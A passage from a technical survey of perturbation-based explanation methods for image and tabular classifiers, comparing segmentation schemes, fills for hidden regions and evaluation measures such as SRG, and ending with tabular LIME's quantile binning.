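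Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher's method treats the picture as a graph, with an edge between each pair of neighbouring pixels and a weight on each edge for their difference in colour. It goes through the edges from the smallest difference to the largest. It merges the two regions on either side of an edge if the difference is at most

Int(C) + k / |C|

for both of them, where Int(C) is the largest difference it has already accepted inside region C, |C| is the number of pixels in C, and k is the scale setting. A single pixel therefore tolerates a difference of k, while a region of 1,000 pixels tolerates only k/1,000 more than it already contains. A patch of grass, which is full of small contrasts, goes on absorbing grass, whereas a smooth sky stops at a faint edge. A larger k gives larger segments, but as scikit-image notes, their size and number can vary greatly with local contrast.

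The watershed method measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel and treats the result as a landscape in which edges are ridges. It then floods the landscape from a set of starting points until the basins meet. On scikit-image's portrait it produced 256 segments, compared with 194 for Felzenszwalb's method, 196 for SLIC and 695 for quickshift. With quickshift's segments, LIME's regression would have to estimate 695 coefficients from only 1,000 samples, the default number.

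These algorithms are usually used to cut a picture into more pieces than it has objects, so that another program can work on the pieces, and none of them was made for explanations. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lists cases where quickshift gives poor segments: overlapping objects, noisy pictures, zebra stripes, and medical images in which different organs have nearly the same brightness. In such pictures a single segment can contain parts of two objects, and larger segments make this more likely. An explanation cannot distinguish between parts of the same segment, even if they mean different things to a doctor, as Laguna, Heidenreich and colleagues point out in *ExpLIMEable*, which presents a tool for comparing LIME's settings on brain scans.

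### Text boxes, hand-drawn outlines and foundation models

A scanned page has few objects like those in a photograph. It consists of text blocks, columns, tables and margins, and superpixels cut across all of them. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* instead takes its segments from a character-recognition program, which draws a box around each piece of text. The boxes leave out logos, ruled lines and empty margins, so the study also lays a grid over the page. Each box stays whole, and the part of each grid cell outside the boxes becomes another segment. A 1 × 1 grid turns the entire background into one segment, while a 30 × 10 grid can add as many as 300.

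A person can also draw the segments. In Hryniewska and colleagues' tool, the user outlines an object or uploads a ready-made mask, and k-means then divides the inside and the outside separately, so no segment crosses the outline. The user chooses how many segments to make in each area, and the program suggests numbers that make all segments about the same size. This is useful when an expert has already marked the relevant area. For example, with a network that classifies lung disease, the user can load the outlines from a dataset of lung lesions and see whether the outlined areas matter to the prediction. However, drawing is slow, and the user has to guess beforehand which outlines are worth testing.

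Foundation models for segmentation can draw such outlines automatically. Segment Anything (SAM), from Meta, has learned from a very large collection of pictures to find whole objects and their parts. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, use it in a version of LIME called DSEG-LIME. They prompt SAM with a grid of points, which yields many overlapping masks, such as one for a car and others for its doors and windshield. LIME needs segments that do not overlap and that cover the picture, so several steps follow:

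1. The program discards masks smaller than 500 pixels.
2. It arranges the others in a tree. A mask becomes the child of a larger one according to how much of its area lies inside it.
3. It takes the masks at the top level of the tree as segments and assigns any leftover pixels to the nearest segment.
4. LIME fits its surrogate to these segments as usual.
5. If the user wants more detail, the program adds the children of the highest-scoring segments and fits again.

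In a photograph that a network labelled "airliner" with a probability of 0.86, the aircraft is one segment in the first round, and a second round can examine its parts. The 500-pixel cut-off is the area of a square about 22 pixels wide. A distant ball of that size would end up in a neighbouring segment, and the explanation could not single it out.

In *Explain Any Concept*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023) use SAM's masks as the players in a Shapley calculation. To avoid running the network for every mask, they train a small substitute for each picture. The substitute takes the vector of zeros and ones, predicts the features the network would compute just before its last layer, and passes them through a frozen copy of that layer. They fit the substitute to a limited number of real runs, then estimate the Shapley values from 50,000 samples of it. They describe the method as model-agnostic, but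 copying the last layer requires access to the network's weights.

Segments that people recognise are easier to discuss, but the network may not use the same ones. It may respond to a texture that fills one corner of the "dog" segment, or to the contrast between the dog and the grass. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that explanations users find intuitive may not reflect how the model works. SAM can also be unsuited to the subject matter. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) warns that Explain Any Concept could be misapplied to medical images and use unrelated concepts such as cats and trains.

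Newer segmenters give the user more control over the units. *SAM 3* (2025) accepts a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and returns a mask for every matching object. A user could name the units of an explanation beforehand and treat all the buses in a picture as one unit, even if they do not touch.

### Splitting regions where the score changes

All these methods divide the image before the network scores any altered copies, although DSEG-LIME can later refine a few segments. If the segments are too coarse where it matters, LIME cannot correct them, and making them finer everywhere multiplies the number of coefficients. A hierarchical method starts with very large regions and divides only those that affect the score.

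The partition explainer in SHAP, the software package that implements Lundberg and Lee's methods, divides an image by cutting rectangles in half across their longer side. Suppose the network scores the original image at 0.9, the fully hidden image at 0.1, the left half alone at 0.2 and the right half alone at 0.7. Revealing the left half raises the score by 0.1 when the right half is hidden and by 0.2 when it is visible, so the left half's value is the average, 0.15. Revealing the right half raises the score by 0.6 or 0.7, so its value is 0.65. The two values add up to 0.8, the difference between the scores for the original and the fully hidden image. The program then cuts the right half, because its value is larger, and leaves the left half whole.

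The values that result are called Owen values, after the game theorist Guillermo Owen. In *ShapBPT*, Rashid and colleagues write them as a recursion. Let T be a region that divides into T₁ and T₂, let Q be the set of other regions that are currently visible, and let pixel i be in T₁. Then

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁)

and where the program stops dividing, the pixels of T share its contribution equally:

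Ωᵢ(Q, T) = [ v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q) ] / |T|

The program evaluates each half twice, once with the other half visible and once with it hidden, but the remaining regions are always visible or hidden as a whole.

That restriction saves a lot of computation but changes the attributions. Suppose a detector outputs 1 only if three segments A, B and C are all visible. Their Shapley values are 1/3 each. If the hierarchy first separates C from the pair A and B, C gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each, although all three are equally necessary. SHAP's documentation presents the same property as an advantage, because a group of correlated features gets the credit it would have had as a single feature, however the network responds when only some of those features are removed. For a linear model, Owen and Shapley values are identical.

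The documentation describes the number of runs needed for a balanced tree as quadratic, while Rashid and colleagues describe it as exponential. Both are right, because the number is quadratic in the number of leaves and exponential in the depth. Each further level doubles both the number of regions and the number of settings in which the program examines each one, so a tree of depth d has 2^d leaves and the number of runs grows as 4^d. Dividing a 224 × 224 picture down to single pixels would take on the order of 2.5 billion runs. In practice the user sets a limit of, say, 1,000 runs, and the program keeps dividing the region with the largest total value until it reaches that limit. It may therefore never divide a region that contains strong evidence both for and against a class, because the total for such a region can be near zero.

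Halving rectangles wastes runs when the object is not rectangular, since the program has to go down many levels before the pieces fit its outline. *ShapBPT* replaces the rectangles with a binary partition tree built from the picture itself. The algorithm starts with every pixel as its own region and repeatedly merges the two adjacent regions with the smallest value of

(colour range)² × area × √perimeter

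all measured on the region they would form together, with the squared colour ranges added up over the three channels. The first factor keeps different colours apart, and the area factor prevents one region from swallowing everything, which keeps the tree balanced. After n − 1 merges, all n pixels are in a single region, and reading the tree from the top down gives a sequence of cuts that mostly follow visible boundaries. The network's scores then determine which region to cut next, as in SHAP, but the colours have already fixed where the cut runs. A white dog in snow may well join the snow before it joins its own collar.

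Rashid and colleagues did not use SAM to build such a tree because its masks do not form a regular hierarchy, and the Owen formula requires every region to divide completely into parts that don't overlap. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) argues that the axis-aligned and SLIC segmentations already in use violate consistency properties on which Owen values depend, and proposes a segmentation that keeps the levels of the hierarchy semantically aligned.

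### Filling the hole

An image classifier needs pixel values in place of a removed segment, whereas a text classifier can read a sentence with a word missing. By default, LIME fills the segment with its mean colour. Sokol and Flach's test on a photograph of an Eskimo dog shows that this may remove little information. In the 2020 version of the test, the network gave the original photograph a probability of 83%. The probability was still 77% when all segments but one were filled with their mean colours, but fell to 9% when the same segments were black. For an additive surrogate to fit these probabilities, the coefficients of the hidden segments must add up to 6 percentage points with the mean-colour fill and 74 with the black fill.

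The 2024 version of the test gave similar results for these two fills. Sokol and Flach also added a third, which gave each hidden segment its own random colour, and that picture scored 56%. The colours were meaningless, but the boundaries between the hidden segments remained visible, and many of them followed the edges of the dog. A single black fill erases these boundaries and leaves only the outline of the visible segment.

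Replacing segments with their mean colour works worst when they are small or uniform. If a piece of clear sky is the same blue throughout, the replacement changes nothing, and the segment's coefficient will be zero even if the network relies heavily on blue sky. Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for linear models implies the same. Blurred backgrounds have the same problem. Smaller segments are also more uniform because neighbouring pixels are alike, so even with every segment "removed", the picture is a mosaic that still resembles the original. If each segment is a single pixel, its mean colour is the pixel's own colour and nothing can be removed.

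Sokol and Flach checked how general this is. They divided ImageNet photographs into between 5 and 40 segments with SLIC, hid increasing numbers of them at random using eleven different fills, and measured the change in the probability Inception v3 gave to its original top class. The six fixed colours, which included black, white and pink, had nearly the same effect as each other and as the randomly chosen colours. Filling with the mean colour changed the prediction clearly less, and the gap widened as the number of segments rose. Giving each segment its own random colour made a negligible difference here, so the effect of boundaries in the dog photograph may be unusually strong.

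A fixed colour removes more, but the colour itself can affect the prediction. If the network uses blue as evidence for sky or water, a blue fill adds evidence as well as removing some. The similar curves for all the fixed colours only partly rule this out, because averaging over many photographs can hide a strong bias in a few classes. A fill also has no effect on a segment that is already that colour. Laguna and colleagues fill segments of brain scans with black, which leaves the black area around the skull unchanged. On scanned documents, a black fill changes a blank white margin more than it changes a block of text, and produces a page unlike any in the classifier's training data.

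The network may then respond to how strange the picture looks instead of to what is missing. Agarwal and Nguyen show this with a photograph for which a classifier gave "freight car" a probability of 0.832. When a grey patch covered part of the car, the probability fell to 0.391. When LIME greyed out much of the background and left the car visible, it fell to 0.003. It is more plausible that the classifier fails on a car surrounded by grey shapes than that the background matters far more than the car.

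Blurring a segment keeps the picture closer to a natural one. In *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022) replace a hidden segment with a blurred, noisy or lower-contrast copy of itself. They also measure how close each altered picture is to the original with a score designed to match human perception, instead of comparing masks. They acknowledge that a stronger distortion hides more information but moves the picture further from natural ones. Much of the information can survive blurring. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 photographs completely, the classifier still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32. The attributions can only account for the difference between the scores of the original and blurred pictures, so the explanation leaves out whatever the network recognises from coarse shapes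 and colours.

A mask with values between 0 and 1 softens the edges around a hole by blending the original pixels with the fill. Meaningful Perturbation, a method by Fong and Vedaldi that Agarwal and Nguyen build on, learns a mask of 28 × 28 values and enlarges it to the size of the picture, which spreads each transition over several pixels. It searches for the smallest area whose blurring lowers the score, which requires the network's gradients. The same softening would work on segment edges, although pixels near an edge would then belong partly to two segments.

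Changing a segment without removing it can also be informative. Hryniewska and colleagues let the user recolour, move, rotate or resize an outlined area. In one example, a skin-lesion classifier labelled a picture as an ordinary mole with a probability of 55%. After they changed the mole's colour, the classifier labelled it "benign keratosis" with a probability of 99.8%. After they removed the hairs around it, the most likely class was melanoma. The hair result is more worrying because hair should not affect the diagnosis, though the classifier was right only 65% of the time. Hiding or showing the whole mole could not have separated the effect of its colour from that of its shape.

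### Generated content

A generative inpainter is a network trained to fill holes in images with plausible content, so the altered images look more like the classifier's training images. Agarwal and Nguyen used the inpainter DeepFill in three explanation methods, including LIME. In one test, they cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs along its outline, filled the hole in four ways, and measured how often Inception v3 still identified the species correctly. Its accuracy was 92.3% on the originals, 26.4% after blurring, 13.3% with a grey fill, 8.9% with inpainting and 4.4% with random noise.

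They conclude that inpainting removes the telltale features more effectively than blur or grey. A grey hole in the shape of a bird still shows the bird's shape, especially with segmenters such as SAM that follow outlines closely. But noise does even better on the same measure, although the resulting images are unrealistic. Low accuracy can mean that the evidence is gone or that the fill has confused the classifier, and the test can't distinguish the two. Some of the remaining 8.9% may also be legitimate, since a branch or a stretch of water can help identify the species.

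The versions with an inpainter matched or beat the originals on tests of whether the explanations locate the object and whether deleting the highlighted areas lowers the score. They were also less sensitive to settings such as patch size. This is compatible with the finding in *Inpainting Insights* that inpainting made LIME's rankings less stable from run to run, because that finding concerns sensitivity to random masks rather than to settings.

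Inpainting makes the explanation depend on a second model. Where the grey patch had covered part of the freight car, the inpainter completed the car, so the probability fell less than it had with grey. That part then gets a small attribution because the rest of the picture makes it predictable, even if the classifier relies on it. The attribution now measures what a segment adds beyond what the inpainter can guess from its surroundings. A user who sees a low number cannot tell whether the classifier ignores the segment or the inpainter has redrawn it.

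Inpainters also do badly on many of the masks that surrogates need. Agarwal and Nguyen used DeepFill to fill in the background around a visible bird, a task it had not been trained for, and it added feathers and beaks to the background. LIME typically hides about half the segments, and KernelSHAP relies heavily on masks that hide nearly all of them. When only one segment is visible, the inpainter generates nearly the whole picture. A better generator would produce more convincing backgrounds, but the classifier's score would still depend on what the generator tends to produce. Agarwal and Nguyen found that their overall results were much the same with a newer version of DeepFill.

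DeepFill took 0.2 seconds per picture on a graphics processor, or a little over three minutes for LIME's 1,000 samples. Finding an inpainter trained on the right kind of picture can be a bigger obstacle than speed. In 2019 Agarwal and Nguyen knew of no public alternatives to the two DeepFill versions that covered both of their photo collections. Hryniewska and colleagues avoid a second network by solving an equation that continues the surrounding colours smoothly into the hole, which suits small gaps in plain surroundings such as skin.

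Another option is to change how the classifier processes removed segments. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) combines SAM's segments with a masking technique for convolutional networks to reduce the noise that ordinary fills introduce. This method doesn't need a generator, but it works only on convolutional networks and requires access to their internal layers.

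## What tests show about the choice of segments

Researchers compare segmentations by explaining the same images with different segments and scoring the explanations. Nobody knows the true contribution of each segment in a real network, so the scores measure indirect signs of quality, such as whether an explanation is repeatable and whether removing its highest-ranked segments changes the network's output.

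### The measures

The usual measure of repeatability is Spearman's rank correlation. Two runs of LIME on one picture each rank its n segments, and d is the difference between a segment's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [ n (n² − 1) ]

Identical rankings give a ρ of 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. With five segments, swapping either the top two or the bottom two gives 0.9, but a user who looks only at the strongest segments would notice only the swap at the top. In a picture with 100 segments, most of the ranks that go into ρ belong to segments with hardly any effect.

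R² is the share of the variation in the network's scores, over all the sampled masks, that the surrogate reproduces.

Deletion and insertion test whether a ranking of segments matches their effect on the network's score. In deletion, a program starts with the full picture, hides the segments from most to least important, and records the score after each step. A good ranking makes the score fall early, so a smaller area under the score curve is better. In insertion, the program starts with everything hidden and restores the segments in the same order. A larger area is better here because the score should rise early.

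In the earlier example, a photograph scores 0.9 when segments A and B are both visible, 0.3 when A is visible without B, and 0.1 otherwise. The ranking A, B, C gives deletion scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.30, and insertion scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.55.

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) combines the two curves into the symmetric relevance gain (SRG). SRG is the area under the curve when the least influential segments are removed first, minus the area when the most influential are removed first. Removing C, then B, then A produces the same pictures as inserting A, then B, then C, but in reverse order, so SRG equals the insertion area minus the deletion area, which is 0.25 here.

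Blücher and colleagues introduced SRG because the fill that replaces removed segments limits how much a ranking can change the area under each curve. If the score averages 0.6 while segments disappear in random order, a perfect ranking can lower the deletion area by at most 0.6 and raise the insertion area by at most 0.4. A fill that lowers this average reduces the first limit and raises the second by the same amount, so they still add up to 1. The researchers ranked several explanation methods under 40 combinations of fill, number of segments and network. Removing the most influential segments first produced 17 different rankings of the methods, removing the least influential first produced 23, and SRG produced 7.

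All three areas depend only on the order of the segments. In the example, LIME's bandwidth affects the coefficients but not their order, so SRG stays the same.

### Scanned documents

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* compares nine segmentations for LIME. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories. The researchers explained its decisions on invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which it often confuses. They hid segments by filling them with black.

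| Segments | Consistency (ρ) | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, background as one segment | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, background in a 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
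| Text boxes, background in a 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes, background in a 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes, background in a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes alone have the best insertion and deletion scores, and the 4 × 4 grid has the most repeatable rankings. Quickshift, LIME's default, is the least consistent. The areas under its insertion and deletion curves are almost equal, as they would be for a random ranking.

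Much of the difference in consistency comes from the number of segments, which is only 16 for the 4 × 4 grid. When the researchers kept the text boxes intact and cut the background into smaller and smaller cells, consistency fell from 0.875 to 0.615, well below SLIC's 0.792, although the boxes still followed the layout. The researchers attribute the instability of SLIC and quickshift partly to segments that ignore the structure of the page, but these results suggest that too many segments are enough to cause it.

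A different problem with R² is that it can rise simply because the regression has more coefficients. It rises from 0.244 on the 10 × 10 grid to 0.285 on the 30 × 10 grid, while the rankings become less repeatable. An unpenalised regression like this one with 300 coefficients, fitted to 1,000 samples of pure noise, would reach an R² of about 0.3 on those same samples. Quickshift's R² is well above SLIC's, which may also be due to its many coefficients. With very few segments, R² can be high simply because merging improved the fit, as in the three-segment example.

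The text boxes with a single background segment have the highest R² in the table, but their insertion area is smaller than their deletion area, giving an SRG of −0.18. Reversing the ranking would have improved both scores, so a good fit on half-hidden pages evidently does not guarantee a useful ranking. Blacking out the background hides most of the page and probably changes how the classifier responds to the rest, an interaction that a linear surrogate cannot represent.

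The lead of text boxes alone may partly reflect an easier test for the classifier. That segmentation covers only the boxes, so margins, logos and ruled lines apparently stay visible throughout, whereas insertion with SLIC or a grid starts from an entirely black page.

The study's most practical result concerns a known fault in RVL-CDIP. Many of its pages carry category-specific identification codes, and earlier researchers found that classifiers rely on these codes in a quarter to half of their predictions. LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important segment on 15 of 60 pages. With SLIC segments, the code was in the top five on only 5 of those 15. On the other 10, its average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71, so an analyst who looked at the highlighted segments would have missed it.

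The researchers attribute this to the size of SLIC's segments, which take in the paper around the small code. Size can't be the whole explanation, because hiding the larger segment still hides the code. SLIC also sometimes splits a code between segments, and Garreau and Mardaoui showed with a shape detector how quickly LIME's coefficients can shrink when that happens. Blackening the paper around the code may also affect the classifier's output. The study doesn't report how many pages had a code that the classifier relied on but the text boxes missed. Covering only the code on each page and running the classifier again would show how often that happened.

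### Photographs

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, recombined the steps of explanation methods in over 300 ways. They explained the top predictions of three networks, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which took close to a billion runs. They divided the photographs using either a 7 × 7 grid or SLIC with 49 centres, so both gave about the same number of segments. They calculated attributions with the regressions of LIME and KernelSHAP, two older methods, and RISE, which gives each segment the average score of the pictures in which it is visible.

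With LIME's regression, SRG averaged 15.0% on the grid and 17.4% on SLIC's segments. Pihlgren and Främling also tried fading hidden segments gradually into the fill at their edges and giving each pixel a weighted average of the attributions of the segments around it. Together, these changes raised SRG to 16.8% on the grid and 18.2% on SLIC's segments. For any one segmentation, switching between LIME, KernelSHAP, RISE and one of the older methods changed SRG by only 0.9 to 1.4 points. The other older method is not comparable because it ran with only the simplest masks.

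The choice of masks mattered more than any of this. With 4,000 or 8,000 masks per picture, LIME's regression gave an SRG of 25.8% when the masks were random and 18.2% when they were chosen roughly as KernelSHAP chooses them, starting with nearly complete and nearly empty pictures. Even KernelSHAP's own regression did better with random masks, at 24.0% against 18.8%. This is weak evidence against KernelSHAP's usual sampler, because Pihlgren and Främling worked through the masks by size and stopped when they had enough, which may have covered some segments less often than others.

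The differences between methods are small partly because SRG ignores the size of the attributions, so two methods can give a segment different attributions and still get the same score. When each mask hides a single segment, all five methods rank the segments identically and score 13.3%. The scores differ when there are few masks. With 50 random masks, RISE scored 16.0%, but LIME and KernelSHAP scored only 6.8%. LIME and KernelSHAP fit a regression with 50 unknowns, one for each of the 49 segments plus a constant, so 50 masks leave no spare data to average out the noise.

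Some of the gain from per-pixel attributions may also come from how the test works. Each step hides about a ninth of the picture, or between five and six of the 49 segments, so it often hides only part of a segment. If all the pixels in that segment have the same attribution, the program hides them in an arbitrary order, whereas per-pixel attributions give it an order to follow.

SLIC did better than the grid on photographs but worse on documents. One reason is that the document study compared 16 grid cells with far more SLIC segments, at least 71 on one page. Dividing documents into text boxes and up to 100 background cells gave an SRG of 0.31, close to SLIC's 0.29.

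The other reason is what the pictures contain. In a photograph, a change of colour often marks the edge of an object, so SLIC tends to separate a dog from the grass, while a square at the dog's edge contains some of both. On a printed page, the sharpest changes in brightness are at the edges of letters. The gap between two columns is blank paper, and its colour doesn't mark where one block of text ends and the next begins. Invoices and forms consist of rows and columns, so rectangles suit them reasonably well.

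The choice of segmentation algorithm may matter less when the algorithms all follow visible edges. *From Pixels to Perception* (2025) describes a classifier that makes its predictions from selected segments. Replacing SLIC with watershed, at a similar number of segments, changed its accuracy from 94.4% to 94.0% on one set of photographs and from 89.5% to 90.1% on another. But this classifier was trained with the segments and could adapt to them, unlike the networks LIME explains, which are trained without segments.

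Smaller units can also score better on medical scans. In *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026) explained a network that outlines lymph nodes and the spleen in CT scans. They compared whole organs, regular blocks, and blocks cut along organ boundaries. The regular blocks often scored best when the researchers removed units in order of importance. A scan typically had several hundred blocks but only about nine organs, and a ranking of blocks can single out part of an organ. Brioso and colleagues nevertheless consider units that follow the organs easier to interpret clinically.

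### The fill in the test

Deletion and insertion tests, like LIME, need something to put in place of hidden segments, and researchers often use the same fill in the explanation and the test. Brioso and colleagues replaced hidden tissue with the value for air both when they calculated the attributions and when they tested them. Pihlgren and Främling used two flat colours, the average of ImageNet in the explanation and the average of the picture in the test. High scores in such tests show that the ranking of segments predicts how the network responds to that kind of fill, but not that it would do so for another kind.

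Blücher and colleagues checked how much it helps to calculate Shapley values with the same fill as the test. In a test with a simple inpainting fill, Shapley values calculated with that fill had an SRG of 0.47, while those calculated with the mean colour had 0.40. The best method that does not remove segments reached 0.35. The matching fill therefore accounts for only part of the Shapley values' lead.

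They also measured how much of the original class's probability remains when segments are removed at random. This quantity changed by an average of 0.188 when they varied the fill, 0.074 when they varied the number of segments, 0.055 when they varied the network and only 0.037 when they varied the segments' shape. They concluded that SAM's segments are generally not worth using to make the altered pictures more reliable. This is compatible with Pihlgren and Främling's results, because a segmentation can have little effect on how the network handles altered pictures and still affect how well an explanation ranks a picture's parts.

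SRG reduces the influence of the fill but doesn't remove it. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested over 15 attribution methods with 11 fills and found that the methods' ranking on the deletion test changed greatly with the fill. They proved that this can happen even with a linear model. Ranking pixels by value times weight scores best if the test sets pixels to zero, but ranking them by weight alone scores best if the test adds random noise.

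Insertion ranked the methods more stably, but Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of its score came from pictures very unlike those the network was trained on. Methods may do well on insertion because they quickly restore a picture the network can handle. When Picard and colleagues included more methods and fills, they also found SRG less consistent than Blücher and colleagues had reported. A difference of two or three points between segmentations measured with one fill could therefore change with another fill.

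### Segments that people recognise

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in an early comparison titled *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, trained a ResNet-50 to detect malaria in pictures of blood cells. For 85 infected cells that it classified correctly, they compared LIME's top segment with an area marked by hand. They used the Jaccard coefficient, which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. The average was 0.52 for quickshift with LIME's settings, 0.86 for Felzenszwalb's method, 0.89 for quickshift with tuned settings, 0.96 for SLIC and 0.98 for a compact version of watershed.

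Schallner and colleagues had tuned every method except the default quickshift to maximise this overlap, so the results mainly measure how well each algorithm can outline a parasite. Values close to 1 are also surprising for areas marked by hand, and may mean that the calculation included background outside both regions. More importantly, a correct explanation would have received a low score if the network had relied on the edge of the cell instead of the parasite. The study is still useful as a warning about default settings, since quickshift's score rose from 0.52 to 0.89 when only its settings changed.

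Knab and colleagues tested DSEG-LIME, which uses SAM's segments, against both the network and people's opinions. They explained the classifier EfficientNetB4's decisions on 100 pictures, using up to three segments per explanation. They adjusted SLIC, quickshift, Felzenszwalb's method and watershed to produce about as many segments as SAM, which produced 21 on average. The coefficients then varied almost equally from run to run, with an average standard deviation of 0.010 for SAM's segments and 0.011 or 0.012 for the others. This supports the view that the instability on scanned documents came largely from the number of segments.

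Removing the highlighted segments changed the predicted class in 72 of the 100 pictures with SAM's segments but in only 39 with SLIC's. Showing only the highlighted segments preserved the class in 77 pictures with SAM, 74 with SLIC and 79 with watershed. SAM's advantage was therefore almost entirely in the removal test. SAM often puts a whole object in one segment, so removing that segment hides the object completely, whereas the other algorithms tend to divide the object and leave part of it visible.

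Results with smaller parts support this explanation. When DSEG-LIME divided its most important segments into their components, removing the highlighted parts changed the class in only 45 pictures, and keeping only those parts preserved it in 63, fewer than with SLIC. Another deletion test hid segments one by one until the class changed, and lower scores were better. With plain LIME, SAM's segments scored 1.12 and SLIC's 0.81. With three variants of LIME, SAM's scores fell to between 0.44 and 0.50, while SLIC's hardly changed. This improvement is hard to interpret because the variants made little difference on the other measures.

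The benefit also depends on the network and the picture. On ResNet-101, removing segments changed the predicted class in 56 pictures with SAM's segments and 40 with SLIC's, a smaller gap than on EfficientNetB4. In a photograph of a hermit crab on sand, SAM returned the entire image as one segment, so LIME had nothing to compare, while SLIC produced usable segments.

The attribution method can matter even when the segmenter is the same. Explain Any Concept and DSEG-LIME both use SAM. In a test on 50 pictures classified by a ResNet, removing the segments that Explain Any Concept selected changed the predicted class in 38 pictures, compared with 27 for DSEG-LIME. Access to the network's last layer may have helped Explain Any Concept, but it took 327 seconds per picture, while DSEG-LIME took 8.

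Knab and colleagues also asked 87 people recruited online to rate explanations of 20 pictures on a scale from 1 to 5. SAM's segments averaged 4.16, Felzenszwalb's 3.25, SLIC's 3.01, watershed's 2.59 and quickshift's 1.99. SAM also led in the tests on the network, but the other methods ranked differently there. People preferred Felzenszwalb's segments to watershed's, but watershed did much better when segments were hidden one by one, scoring 0.79 to Felzenszwalb's 1.49 (lower is better), and its highlighted segments preserved the class more often.

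These ratings measure how intuitive the explanations seemed, not what people learned from them. Pihlgren and Främling also acknowledge that nobody knows whether a high SRG makes an explanation more useful to people. To test understanding, researchers would have to ask people to predict the network's output when particular segments are removed, much as the *LIMETREE* pilot did.

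## Quantile bins for numerical columns

Columns such as age and income are readable without aggregation, unlike the pixels of a photograph. LIME still divides each numerical column into bins, because its surrogate model takes zeros and ones as inputs. A column counts as present (1) when its value is in the same bin as the value in the explained row, and absent (0) otherwise. The explanation has one line per column, such as "age between 36 and 48" followed by a coefficient.

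### How LIME explains a row

LIME starts from a set of training rows, which need not be the ones that trained the network. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe the default procedure for a table of numerical columns:

1. LIME cuts each column at its quartiles, so that each of the four bins holds about a quarter of the training rows. It records the mean and standard deviation of the values in each bin.
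2. To make an artificial row, it draws one of the four bins at random for every column.
3. Inside each drawn bin it draws a value from a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve with that bin's mean and standard deviation, cut off at the bin's edges. The network scores the resulting row.
4. LIME marks a column with 1 if the drawn bin is the one that holds the explained row's value, and with 0 otherwise.
5. It gives the artificial row the weight exp(−m / 2ν²), where m is the number of zeros and ν is the bandwidth.
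6. It fits a ridge regression of the network's scores on the zeros and ones.

For a categorical column, LIME draws a category according to its frequency in the training rows and marks it with 1 if it matches the category in the row being explained. A numerical column can have fewer than four bins because some of its quartiles can be equal. For example, if more than three quarters of its values are zero, as often happens with capital gains, all three quartiles are zero.

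LIME generates 5,000 rows by default. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default bandwidth as √(0.75d), where d is the number of columns, but LIME's documentation gives 0.75√d. For 12 columns, the two formulas give 3 and about 2.6. LIME also limits each explanation to ten columns by default, but the theory below does not include this step.

Most artificial rows are far from the explained one. With 12 columns, they share three bins with it on average, and only about two in 5,000 share nine or more. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes that cutting columns into bins before sampling makes the sample more global than local, and describes the weights as a counterbalance. The counterbalance is weak, because at a bandwidth of 2.6 a row that matches in three columns has a weight of 0.51 and a row that matches in none still has 0.41. The weights also depend only on the number of matching bins and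 ignore the distances between values. If there is a bin edge at 36, an age of 35 is treated as being as far from 37 as an age of 90 is.

### What the coefficients converge to

Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of artificial rows grows, for any model whose output is bounded. When the bandwidth is large, so that all rows count equally, the coefficient of column j approaches

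φ_j → p/(p − 1) × ( E[f | b_j = b_j*] − E[f] )

Here p is the number of bins per column, b_j is the bin drawn for column j, and b_j* is the bin that holds the explained row's value. The averages are over the artificial rows. With p = 2 the factor is 2, which gives the formula that Garreau and Mardaoui found for image segments.

The factor p/(p − 1) turns a comparison with all rows into a comparison with the other bins. The coefficient equals the average score when the column's value comes from the explained row's bin, minus the average score when it comes from any other bin. At smaller bandwidths, the coefficient is the same difference with weighted averages.

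In the large-bandwidth limit, the coefficient for age depends only on the age bin. Each column then has four possible coefficients, one per bin, so 48 numbers are enough to explain every possible row of a 12-column table. At the default bandwidth, the other columns have some influence, but because the weights lie between 0.41 and 1, that influence cannot be large unless the columns interact strongly. A LIME explanation of one row is therefore closer to a summary of the whole model than the word "local" suggests.

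### A straight line cut into four bins

Suppose a model takes a single column x, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and computes f = 2x. The quartiles of x are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

| Bin of the explained row | Average score in this bin | Average score in the other bins | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | −1 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.08 | −1/3 |
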